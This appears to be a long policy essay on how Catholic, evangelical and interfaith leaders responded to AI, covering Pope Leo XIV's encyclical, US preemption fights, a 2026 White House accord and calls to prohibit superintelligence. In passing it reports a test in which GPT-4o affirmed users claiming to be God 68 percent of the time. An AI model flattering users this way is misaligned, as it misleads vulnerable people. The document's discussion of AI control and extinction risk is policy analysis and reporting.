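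Shakeel Hashim objects in Transformer that retraining is a remedy for small-scale unemployment. A translator replaced by AI can become a nurse if AI hasn't replaced nurses too, but she may have nothing to retrain for if AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. Hashim adds that Olah spoke more clearly at the launch about the need to redistribute wealth globally than the pope did in his text. Levin also doubts that the remedies would be enough if AI transforms the whole economy.

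Häggström instead objects that Leo gives too little weight to the prosperity that automation has brought over two centuries, and assumes without much argument that society should remain organised around paid work. Catholic social doctrine does have an argument for this. John Paul II taught in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that people develop as persons through their work, so a generous income would not fully make up for losing it. This may not persuade people who enjoy early retirement, but it explains why Leo could regard mass unemployment as a disaster even if nobody went hungry.

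### Transhumanism and the far future

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and ordinary intelligence. Some posthumanists expect beings very different from today's humans to succeed them. Leo discusses both in paragraphs 115 to 129, recognising that these labels cover many views. He objects to treating the human being as something to perfect or surpass, though he does not condemn medicine or enhancement as such. He argues that this view of human beings makes it easier to regard some lives as less worthy, and to justify "necessary sacrifices" by the weakest for the supposed good of the species.

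He also holds that people often flourish through their limits, because they learn from illness and failure to depend on one another. *A Boomer, But An Augustinian*, an essay in the American religious magazine First Things, goes further and treats limits as something to cherish. But Leo's principle is hard to apply. Levin points out that cancer is also a human weakness, rooted in our genes, and that the Church strongly supports research to cure it. A drug that slowed ageing would prevent a great deal of cancer. Leo accepts the relief of suffering and rejects a purely technical "salvation", but a researcher can't tell from this whether to develop the drug.

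Some of this criticism also applies to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Longtermism shares some history with transhumanism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later did much to develop the case for reducing existential risk. In a 2002 paper on such risks, he counted it as a catastrophe if humanity survived but permanently lost its potential to become posthuman, an outcome Leo would hardly consider catastrophic.

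Bostrom's arithmetic raises a second problem. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he estimates that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years. Suppose a project reduces the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>. The expected gain is

$$10^{16}\times 10^{-8}=10^{8}$$

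or 100 million lives. If only the total mattered, this tiny reduction would justify sacrificing a million people alive today. Leo's remark about "necessary sacrifices" is a good reply to anyone who reasons like this, because in his view one person's dignity is not a quantity to trade against someone else's benefit.

Most longtermists don't reason like this. William MacAskill, who wrote the best-known defence of the view, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), warns against violating people's rights in the hope of long-run gains. Leo thinks that solidarity extends to future generations and that decisions about AI must take them into account. A Catholic can therefore agree with a moderate longtermist that people who do not yet exist matter. The case for AI safety does not depend on longtermism, because preventing a disaster that would kill everyone alive is reason enough to act, even for someone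 who considers only the next fifty years.

### The missing catastrophe

Leo never mentions AGI, superintelligence or the possibility that AI could cause human extinction in the encyclical. Hashim calls it dated and says the parts on biased algorithms, water use and control of data resemble an AI ethics paper from 2022. He also quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the pope should have considered what people ought to do once they are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTMH*, a long review in his AI newsletter, welcomes the pope's moral clarity but sees "central errors" in the text.

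Häggström worries that because Leo writes at such length about the dangers of AI but leaves out extinction, readers will conclude that extinction is too remote to take seriously. He traces the omission to paragraph 99, where Leo denies that AI has real intelligence. Häggström thinks this view makes the danger easy to dismiss, but he grants that a Christian who believes in souls can hold the view more coherently than a secular critic who says that AI is only statistics.

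His explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. *Antiqua et Nova* takes the same view of machines and still discusses extinction, so Leo could have discussed it too. More likely, several things kept the subject out, including Catholic social doctrine's focus on workers and the poor.

A Christian reviewer from the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good, was more surprised that Leo left out biological weapons. AI might help someone make a deadly virus without being superintelligent or escaping anyone's control, and the Holy See has long opposed such weapons. Leo could easily have added a sentence condemning the use of AI to create them, without making any prediction about AGI.

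Leo's defenders can cite paragraph 98 to explain the silence. If every statement about AI may soon be out of date, a pope who expects people to read his encyclical in a century has reason to avoid forecasts. A reader commenting on Hashim's article wrote that nobody knows whether progress in AI will continue or level off, and that exaggerated warnings could backfire. Some also suspect that warnings of doom help companies sell their products. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) uses the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for this, and praises Leo for discussing AI in terms that did not come from the companies selling it.

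These points justify caution about dates and probabilities, but not complete silence. Leo could have called extinction uncertain and still asked developers to rule it out before going further. Many people who warn of extinction, including Häggström, have no AI product to sell.

Levin offers a stronger defence. He regrets the omission and wants another encyclical before AGI arrives, but he reads the call to disarm AI as direct support for international work on AGI safety. If Leo wants companies and governments to stop racing, share power and accept oversight, it may matter little that his reasons differ from those of safety advocates. The defence holds up for some policies better than others:

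| What safety advocates want | What Leo supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An end to the race between companies and countries | Freeing AI from competition for dominance | Any limit on what a competitor may build |
| Outside testing of the strongest models | "Rigorous evaluation" and independent oversight | Which dangers to test for, and whether a failed test blocks release |
| An international agreement | A shared framework to curb the technological arms race | Rules for training advanced AI, since he raises the framework in his discussion of war |
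| A conditional prohibition on superintelligence | Nothing explicit | The whole demand |
| Safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons | Nothing explicit | The whole demand |

Leo writes in the encyclical that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". In context, he is writing about what makes people human, which he identifies as their capacity for relationship and love. A machine could outperform everyone at science and strategy without surpassing humanity in that sense. A campaigner could still read the line as forbidding superintelligence, and on that reading it could fill the fourth row.

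Leo's aims can also conflict with those of AI safety advocates. He counts algorithms and data among the goods that should benefit everyone, and he condemns AI monopolies. Some safety advocates would rather have a few closely supervised developers, because fewer laboratories are easier to inspect. They may also want to keep a dangerous model secret, while Leo's principles suggest sharing its benefits widely. Developers could share a model's benefits without publishing the model itself, so the conflict isn't total. But an agreement that left advanced AI to a few governments and companies could reduce the risk of extinction while producing much of the concentrated power that Leo fears.

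### Criticism from conservatives and other Catholics

Some American conservatives welcomed the encyclical. Jay Richards (2026), in *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, called it "perfectly timed" and liked Leo's refusal to treat technology as inherently evil. A conservative Catholic living in Silicon Valley was more critical in *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, published in First Things. This reviewer admired paragraph 99, which Häggström blames for the omission, but wished Leo had gone further and called it a grave error, or even a serious sin, to treat AI as more than a machine.

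The reviewer complains that Leo then weakens this point by conceding that a chatbot's imitation of friendship can be "genuinely helpful". The reviewer thinks the gravest danger of AI is a machine that seems conscious and can manipulate people better than any human could, and that Leo spends too much of the encyclical on the concerns of the progressive left, such as the environmental cost of data centres and prejudice in AI models. Hashim considered much the same topics old news, but he would have replaced them with catastrophic risk.

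Both critics underestimate how naturally these topics follow from Catholic social doctrine, which puts the poor first. A poorly paid data labeller in Africa is already suffering an injustice, whatever happens with superintelligence. But in nearly 43,000 words, Leo could have covered both the labeller and the larger dangers.

The First Things reviewer also objects to Olah's presence at the launch. The reviewer argues that because Silicon Valley moves so fast, patient dialogue with the Church gives a company moral approval without slowing it down. The worry is serious because much of the pope's influence depends on his independence. *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*, an article in the technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that outsiders listen to him because he seems to have no special interest, unlike companies with a product to sell. Appearing with a company founder could weaken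 that impression, although Olah used the occasion to say that laboratories like his need outside scrutiny.

*We Have to Do It Ourselves*, an essay in the Catholic magazine The Lamp, argues that the encyclical is too vague to change anyone's behaviour. A programmer could read all of Leo's reflections on human uniqueness without having second thoughts about his industry, and a student could read them and still let AI take his notes. The criticism is fair as far as personal conduct is concerned. Before the encyclical, Leo had given more practical advice. He told priests not to use chatbots to write their homilies, and he told a student to use AI so that "if it disappeared tomorrow, you would still know how to think".

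### The Vatican commission and the American bishops

Leo approved a Vatican commission on AI on 3 May 2026, before he signed the encyclical. *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026), the decree by Cardinal Michael Czerny that established the commission, lists seven members: the Vatican departments for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication, and the pontifical academies for life, for sciences and for social sciences. Each sends a representative, and the members take turns coordinating the work for a year at a time, starting with Czerny's department, human development.

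The Inter-Dicasterial Commission has the modest job of helping its members exchange information about their AI projects, including policies on how the Holy See uses AI. The decree gives it no power to negotiate with governments or examine companies. The commission could still be useful, because several parts of the Vatican had been working on AI separately, and the two science academies could contribute expertise that the encyclical lacked.

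The American bishops formed their own task force in September. The journalist Gina Christian (2026) reports in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* that they were also meeting technology leaders and lawmakers. The bishops are better placed than the Vatican to influence the leading American AI companies because they can lobby Congress directly, as their committee chairmen did by letter in 2025.

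### Catholic responses to the calls for a slowdown

The task force appeared just as several AI leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, were calling for slower development. By late September, the AI employees' appeal to the American government to help pace automated AI development had nearly 1,400 signatures. Molly Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, wrote that the pope had been talking about a pause long before then. This is broadly true, but in the encyclical he defends slowing down in general terms and does not propose a halt to training with a date or condition for ending it.

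Two Catholic experts supported the AI leaders in interviews with Gina Christian (2026), in *Experts*. One of them, Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a chatbot trained on Church teaching, called the leaders' appeals "reasonable" and "overdue". He wants the most powerful AI developers to slow down, but he is also enthusiastic about using the technology. In November he described AI as potentially one of history's greatest vehicles for evangelisation, according to Fionn Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*.

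Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University and a member of a Vatican working group on AI, argued that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so their judgement deserves great respect. That is a good reason to believe their warnings but a poor reason to let them decide how fast AI develops, because a slowdown designed by a handful of companies would leave the decision with the few people whose power worries Leo in paragraph 107. A government could act on the companies' warnings without giving them that control, but President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in".

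In July, Leo had urged international dialogue about AI and called the moment an "epochal turning point" (The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*). In his speech to AI researchers on 30 October, he set out five considerations for the future of AI (Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). In the same speech, he called the search for international institutions the "most urgent" task, according to the Associated Press.

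In that speech he preferred a trustworthy system to a more powerful one that nobody can adequately control, which is closer to the safety advocates' central fear than anything in the encyclical's chapter on AI. This also suggests that he had not firmly concluded in May, when he was silent on the danger, that it is unreal. But a speech to researchers has less authority than an encyclical, and a bishop who wants to cite papal teaching on loss of control still has little to quote.

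## Evangelicals and conservative Protestants in United States AI politics

Two American ministers advised President Trump against building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" a year before Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical that never mentions superintelligence. They wrote as evangelicals, Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible and the need for personal conversion. White evangelicals have voted heavily for Trump, so his administration listens to their leaders, who have a lot to lose by opposing it. Most of what evangelical bodies have published on AI, before and since the ministers wrote, is about other AI issues.

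### The Southern Baptist statements

In April 2019 the ERLC, the Southern Baptists' policy arm, released a statement of principles on AI. Each of its 12 articles pairs things the signers affirm with things they deny. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) quotes the main articles. The signers affirm that AI may inform people's moral decisions, but they deny that anyone can hand over moral responsibility to "any form of AI that will ever be created". They also deny that the use of AI is morally neutral, and they condemn its use for sexual pleasure. They hold that even informed consent does not by itself make it right to exploit someone's personal data.

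An AI safety advocate would look for support in the denial that technology should ever "usurp or subvert" the dominion that God gave to humanity alone. Taken literally, this forbids building a system that takes control away from people. But in the last article the signers say that they "do not fear what is to come", because nothing people make can thwart God's plan or supplant humanity as the bearers of his image. This claim concerns humanity's standing with God and does not mean that a machine could not kill a billion people. Christians have not usually thought that God's plan rules out disasters such as plagues. Russell Moore, then the ERLC's president, said around the same time that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI.

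Some evangelicals who worked in technology were lukewarm about the document. An AI scientist quoted in WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019) found it disappointing. David Brenner, of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that it was stronger on theory than on practical problems. Tripp Parker, who led machine learning work at Amazon, called it somewhat "anemic" about the effect of sin on the people developing AI. Parker's complaint matters most for policy, because a Christian who believes sin distorts everyone's motives has good reason to distrust a company that promises to police itself.

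In 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting adopted a resolution titled *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They resolved that human dignity must be central to any regulation of AI, and said that the Fall, humanity's original turn away from God, has damaged the way people develop it. They expected AI to "surpass human ability in particular ways". They called on government and industry leaders to develop, regulate and use it "with the utmost care and discernment", but this request is too vague for anyone to show that a company has ignored it.

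The delegates also confessed that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time and in His own way". They did not infer from this that AI cannot cause human extinction. That inference would be a reckless basis for policy, since the same reasoning would excuse a government from preparing for nuclear war. Still, the belief that God will decide when the world ends probably affects priorities. For a secular safety advocate, extinction would destroy everything of value. A Christian who expects the resurrection of the dead would think it a horror but not the end of everything, and might worry as much about a technology that led millions of people away from God.

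The ERLC described the resolution to Congress in slightly more pointed terms than the text itself uses. In a letter to members of Congress, Leatherwood (2024), then the ERLC's president, wrote that the resolution calls on policymakers to "proactively engage and shape" the new technologies. In the resolution, the delegates assign that task to themselves: "We must proactively engage". The change is small, since a different clause does address government leaders, but the ERLC would not have needed it if the resolution had been more specific.

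Southern Baptist delegates have since concentrated on other subjects. In 2025 they adopted eight resolutions (Wilkey, 2025, *Resolutions reflect SBC’s doctrinal commitments, cultural concerns at Dallas gathering*), on topics including marriage, abortion pills and international religious freedom (Barkley, 2025, *Resolutions Include Moral Clarity, Sports Betting, Banning Pornography*). None of the eleven texts in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) is about AI. The closest concerns the church "in a digital age", and its main point is that believers must meet in person and that nobody can be baptised virtually. Delegates adopted eleven resolutions in June 2026 (Religion News Service, 2026, *Southern Baptists oppose amnesty, political violence, women pastors at annual meeting*).

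The denomination's agencies have meanwhile turned to advising churches. The ERLC mailed them guides on AI, according to Pathway's *Lenow introduced during ERLC annual meeting report* (2026), and Lifeway addressed its June 2026 statement to pastors and ministers. Yaffee (2026) reported in *‘No machine bears the image of God’* that the Alabama Baptists' mission board reminded believers in November that AI is a tool that does not supersede faith in God. Individual Baptist writers occasionally go much further. In *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, a Baptist News Global column that represents only its author's views, Monte (2026) discussed AI researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation and cited an industry insider who put the chance of human extinction within a decade above one in ten.

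### The letter to "the AI President"

Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, published an open letter to Trump on 21 May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's web page *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) carries the full text. Moore and Rodriguez approach Trump carefully. They begin by calling him "the AI President" and write that Divine Providence has made him the world's leader to guide AI.

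They then describe the danger, "especially as we approach artificial general intelligence". They rely mostly on people from the technology industry, citing hundreds of AI researchers, "our friend Elon Musk", Bill Gates on mass unemployment, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility that AI ends the world. The only religious authority they name is Leo XIV, who had been pope for less than two weeks. The two evangelicals evidently thought that a Republican president would take Musk more seriously than Scripture on this subject.

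The ministers first reassure him that they want to see the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", not slowing down. Their main request is for an advisory council, or an existing body with the same task, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Its members would include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main motive is not commercial. Moore told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by Business Report (2025), that it is "very perilous when individuals assume for themselves godlike powers" and make decisions for everyone else. Leo later made a similar complaint about a few people deciding what counts as moral. The council would only advise, however, and the ministers did not ask for power to stop a project.

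The letter then turns to the race with other countries. "There is no alternative," they write. "We must win." But they add that America should not pursue victory at any cost. They say it should rapidly develop tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not autonomous machines that exceed human intelligence and that nobody can control. This distinction interested AI safety advocates.

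Near the end, they warn that virtually all religious traditions oppose a world in which work is no longer necessary. This claim is doubtful, since several traditions imagine paradise as a rest from toil. The warning is also hard to reconcile with the wish for acceleration. If AI companies automate jobs as fast as they can, people may lose their work even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants.

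### Whether the demands fit together

The main tension is between winning the AI race and keeping AI under control. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and needs six months to test a new system and repair its faults. It can do the safety work and still release the system first. If its lead is only three months, it must either skip half the work or lose the race. The Chinese company faces the same choice and may cut its own testing in response, which shortens the American lead again. The example is optimistic in assuming that six months is enough, since nobody can tell how long the work will take if nobody yet knows how to control the system.

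Defenders of the letter can reply that the ministers were describing two different kinds of AI. A country could lead the world in software for drug design, weather forecasting and factory work without building an autonomous machine that is more intelligent than its makers. A race to build such software would not produce the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre fears. On this reading, the letter is consistent and summarizes fairly well what many safety advocates want.

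But TIME reported that the race Trump had in mind was the one to AGI, so an instruction to win it could easily sound like permission to build what the ministers opposed. The line between a tool and an autonomous machine is also hard to maintain. A model that becomes better at planning a drug trial often becomes better at planning in general, and a company can make it much more autonomous by giving it a goal and internet access.

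A Chinese company could also build an uncontrollable machine even if America refused to. Preventing that would take an agreement with China, which the ministers do not propose. Their phrase "There is no alternative" suggests that they did not think an agreement was possible. Without one, America could not follow both their advice to win and their advice to hold back once a rival got close.

The talk of winning was probably partly tactical, although many evangelicals sincerely believe it. A letter that asked Trump to slow down would have achieved nothing, because his AI adviser, David Sacks, was warning that regulation would endanger America's lead. But the tactic also let the White House agree with half of the letter and ignore the rest.

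### Signers, sponsors and the White House

Counts of signers differ because people kept adding their names. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* gives about a dozen, Fox News counted 18, and the institute's page lists 32. The most senior church official is Doug Clay, general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. If people in Washington read the letter, it would be because of Clay and the two ministers. Others signed as a "Christian and father" or as a retired Church of England vicar.

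The Future of Life Institute hosted the letter and passed it to journalists as part of a wider effort to find religious allies. A sceptic could therefore see the letter as a safety organisation's message with clergy's names on it. Some of the wording fits that suspicion, especially the sentence about uncontrollable machines. But Moore founded a public relations firm and knew Washington well, so he was unlikely to be anyone's unwitting spokesman, and no AI safety organisation would have chosen to write the passage on racing that way.

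The White House took few actions that the ministers could claim credit for. Its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, aimed to remove regulations that slow AI development. The plan did recommend research on making AI systems easier to understand and control, but it did not include the ministers' council.

### Federal override of state AI laws

Evangelical organisations have been more effective on the narrower question of whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, which lawyers call preemption. The day after Moore and Rodriguez published their letter, the House of Representatives passed Trump's main budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to The Washington Stand's *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans ‘Manipulated’* (2025), about 75 existing laws in 26 states were at risk.

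The Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobbying group whose news outlet is The Washington Stand, openly opposed the clause. Its president, Tony Perkins, blamed "Big Tech" for wanting a "Wild, Wild West", and its religious liberty director, Arielle Del Turco, called the provision "completely unjustifiable". Both supported Trump on most subjects, so attacking part of the most important bill of his second term carried some political risk.

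The less partisan National Association of Evangelicals reached the same conclusion. In *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*, it also objected that the bill tied money for rural and other broadband networks to states not regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The churches cannot take much of the credit, because 40 state attorneys general from both parties, parents' groups and many state legislators had also opposed it.

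Supporters of an override tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. On 24 November 2025, 43 faith leaders wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. MacKenzie reports in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* that the Word & Wisdom coalition led the effort. His employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), campaigns for AI regulation and helped publicise the letter.

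An American religious letter published by ARI (2025) has an unusual mix of signers. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Mat Staver of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal organisation, signed alongside many rabbis, the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and a member of the Buddhism & AI Initiative. The signers ask for protection of children, people whose faces appear in fake pornography, and workers judged by opaque algorithms. They support a strong federal framework but want it to strengthen state laws rather than replace them.

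They do not mention AGI, extinction or loss of control. But an override could have nullified California's September 2025 law, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk. The faith leaders were therefore protecting, apparently without intending to, one of the few binding American rules that safety advocates had won. Such an alliance can work well as long as the same vote serves all its members' goals.

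Congress left the override out of the defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. That exception met a leading demand of the family groups but did nothing for people worried about catastrophic risk. If Congress passed an override on those terms, some of the safety advocates' religious allies might already have what they wanted.

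### A divided right

The case for a federal override of state AI laws comes mainly from business conservatives. In January 2026, a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy group founded by the billionaires Charles and David Koch, asked Congress to suspend some of those laws temporarily. The coalition's letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), argues that a patchwork of state rules threatens national security and that companies need one predictable standard while Congress prepares a lasting framework.

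This argument has some merit. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. A small firm also can't afford fifty compliance teams. Opponents object to the timing. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, told Perkins, "Technology moves fast and Congress moves slow." If Congress suspends the state laws first and then fails to agree on a federal law, nothing replaces them.

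For decades religious conservatives and business conservatives could share a party because both wanted less interference from Washington. AI divides them because many religious conservatives see companies as the threat to the family and state government as its protector. Populists on the right often reach the same position for other reasons, accusing technology companies of censoring conservatives and taking workers' jobs. The donors and officials on the other side regard those companies as America's best hope against China.

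The dispute continued in 2026, when the draft Great American AI Act proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that state legislators urged Congress to reject it. The National Association of Evangelicals had already asked lawmakers in 2025 to oppose any future attempt to limit states' power to regulate AI.

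### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on what the administration now calls "Super Intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. The companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, assign an internal team to check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee everything. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

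The arrangement goes further than the 2025 letter in one respect, because an auditor who examines whether a model behaves as intended is more useful against an uncontrollable machine than a council of ethicists would be. But the companies made the promises on their own behalf, and none of the four commitments requires them to hold back a model while they repair a fault. Clergy and ethicists have no part in the arrangement. CBN News' *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* told its evangelical audience that Sacks, who had by then left his post as the president's AI adviser, had said to reporters that the arrangement needed no new legislation.

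The major evangelical bodies do not seem to have taken a public position on the accord. Not all the Christian politicians and writers who commented on the wider debate were sympathetic to safety advocates. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, is a Southern Baptist and a former trustee of the ERLC. CBN News quotes him dismissing the idea that "everyone will die" as a "Chinese psy-op", meaning propaganda that China spreads to win the AI race. This explanation is poor, since many of the people who warn of extinction are American and British scientists who have been doing so for years.

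The Blaze Media column *It's a big deal* gives a theological reason to distrust regulation. It cites St Paul's teaching that "the letter kills, but the Spirit gives life" and concludes that no law or code can rescue people from the temptations of great power. But Paul was writing about salvation, and few Christians think he meant that laws against theft are useless. Southern Baptists don't apply the argument to pornography. Christianity Today's *Southern Baptists Vote to Denounce Sports Betting, Endorse Bans on Online Porn* (2025) reports that their delegates called that year for the government to ban it online.

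### Priorities that safety advocates rarely raise

Pornography is the clearest example of an issue that evangelicals rank among their top concerns and most safety advocates leave out. In June 2026, the ERLC told delegates that it had backed bills to protect children from pornography and from the advance of AI, and it mentioned this alongside its work against gender transition surgery. Child protection bills draw much broader support, including from people who disagree with the ERLC about nearly everything else.

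Evangelicals also worry about what AI does to families and congregations. RaShan Frost, the ERLC's research director, told CBN News in *AI Starting to Replace Christian Community and Spirit-Led Sermon Prep?* that God made people for community with one another and that Satan has always tried to destroy it. The Washington Stand describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o went along 68 percent of the time with users who claimed to be God or to be speaking with the dead. The publication's readers may see a spiritual danger in this behaviour, while alignment researchers would call it sycophancy, or learned flattery, and would want to fix it for that reason.

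Concerns about religious liberty are harder for safety advocates to accommodate. Christianity Today covered the 2019 statement partly as a response to China, where the authorities use AI to watch and control religious minorities. Evangelicals who think of this example may be wary of a powerful global AI regulator, because governments that persecute Christians could help run it. They may also want the United States to win the AI race, since an American lead might look safer for believers than a Chinese one.

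Some conservative Christians also suspect that AI companies train chatbots to treat traditional views on marriage or abortion as bigotry. Safety advocates seldom discuss this, although it raises the familiar question of whose values a machine should follow. They could reasonably answer that a biased chatbot is less dangerous than a machine that follows nobody's values, but the bias may seem more urgent to parents whose children use the chatbot for homework.

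### Black and Hispanic Protestants

Hispanic evangelicals have been prominent on both sides of the movement's internal politics. Rodriguez used his standing with Trump to write to him, and several officers of Rodriguez's organisation also signed the letter. Gabriel and Jeanette Salguero, who lead the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, signed the November letter to Congress. The two appeals are compatible, but Rodriguez warned the president about machines beyond human control, while the Salgueros asked Congress to let states protect children and workers.

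Christina Edmondson and Ekemini Uwan, founders of Truth's Table, a podcast by and for Black Christian women, also signed the November letter. The Black author Jackie Hill Perry signed the 2019 statement. These are individuals with large audiences, but neither the letter to Trump nor the letter to Congress lists an officer of a historically Black denomination such as the National Baptist Convention or the African Methodist Episcopal Church. That is a serious gap in any coalition that claims to represent American Protestants, particularly because Black churches have long experience of political organising.

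### Evangelicals who welcome AI

Many evangelicals already use AI and like it. The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself* cites a study of Christians by the polling firm Barna Group, in which 48 percent would let AI help with their spiritual growth and 53 percent thought it helps to build meaningful relationships. It also cites a survey in which two-thirds of church leaders used AI for research, communication or preparing sermons. Frost objects to preparing sermons with AI because he thinks it cuts short the study of the text, during which a pastor should meet the Holy Spirit.

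Enthusiasts find Bible translation the most attractive use of AI because it serves a duty evangelicals take very seriously, bringing the gospel to everyone. Roy Moran, who starts churches in Kansas City, told The Lion that translation teams record speakers of languages with few resources and use AI to clean up the audio, so that people can listen to Scripture in their own language. Moran thinks AI is "just a tool" and that everything depends on how people use it, which is hard to reconcile with the ERLC's claim that using AI is never morally neutral.

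Churches that depend on AI every week are unlikely to campaign against the technology as a whole. They could still oppose superintelligence, which they don't need for work such as translation. Moore and Rodriguez took roughly this position in their letter to Trump. They warned him about uncontrollable machines, but also mentioned that their ministries use the latest technology to reach millions of people online.

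## Joint statements on superintelligence and human control

Johnnie Moore signed a call to prohibit superintelligence five months after he warned Trump about machines that nobody can control. Other signers included computer scientists, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry, an outspoken atheist. The call is one of four texts from 2025 and 2026 in which religious figures worked with people of other faiths or none. Three of them would rule out superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The fourth, a policy draft for the G20, makes no recommendation about it.

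### The four texts and their signers

Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan behind the Rome Call, assembled a working group on AI at the Vatican on 12 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The group addressed its appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, to Leo XIV, all global leaders and all people of good will. The full English text, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), lists 18 drafters and three further signers. The drafters include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the musician will.i.am and Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in training data. Benanti appears to be the only cleric. The group calls itself an "independent roundtable" and lists no religious offices, so Benanti did not sign for the Holy See, and Leo was only a recipient.

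The drafters set out eleven principles. The second is that building uncontrollable systems "must be legally prohibited", and that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this "can be done safely and controllably" and the public has clearly consented. The drafters also want a binding treaty and an independent oversight body with powers to enforce it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists are convinced that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 signers at the launch, and the total has since passed 71,000. Hardin names three religious signers: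 Benanti, Moore and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. He calls Moore and Kim "evangelical leaders" and does not say that either signed on behalf of an organisation. The signers do not say who should impose the prohibition, though only governments could.

Moore and Kim signed a second text that week, the *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025), at a summit in Rome organised by the American Security Foundation. The signing was probably on 22 October, the day the superintelligence statement came out. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) gives that date, and The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Elder Gong Invites Faith and Ethics Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Models* gives it as the last day of the summit. Christian Daily International dates the signing to 23 October.

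The signers were Christians and Jews. Besides Kim and Moore, they included Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute in Jerusalem, and Rabbi David Bashevkin of the Jewish group 18Forty. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025) names two more, both scholars at that conservative think tank in Washington. Most signers are listed with their offices but do not claim to sign for an institution. Kristine Torjesen, however, said she signed on behalf of her organisation, BioLogos. Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Latter-day Saints, took part in the summit, but neither news report names him as a signer.

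The Joint Statement is best known for its five principles, such as accuracy and privacy, but the signers also drew a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence before people agree that it is safe and controllable and the broader public wants it. Readers could easily miss this, because two accounts of the statement from the National Association of Evangelicals and a long report in Deseret News do not mention superintelligence.

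The last text, *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026), is a discussion draft from the G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious views to the G20 governments. Richardson wrote it with John Havens, an expert on technical standards, and William Jones, who runs the Future of Life Institute's work with religions. The draft lists contributors but no signers, so it doesn't commit anyone to its positions. The contributors include an Orthodox theologian, an evangelical minister and the head of a Buddhist AI group.

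The G20 writers recommend that governments refuse AI legal personhood, set up a task force on children's well-being and regulate AI companies to an international standard. They mention the call to prohibit superintelligence and its support from Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and African religious leaders, but do not recommend a prohibition. Jones obviously knew the case for including one. The most likely reason for leaving it out is that the writers wanted a constructive dialogue with the Trump administration, whose priorities for its G20 presidency begin with faster technology development.

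| Text | Operative wording | Kind of rule | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
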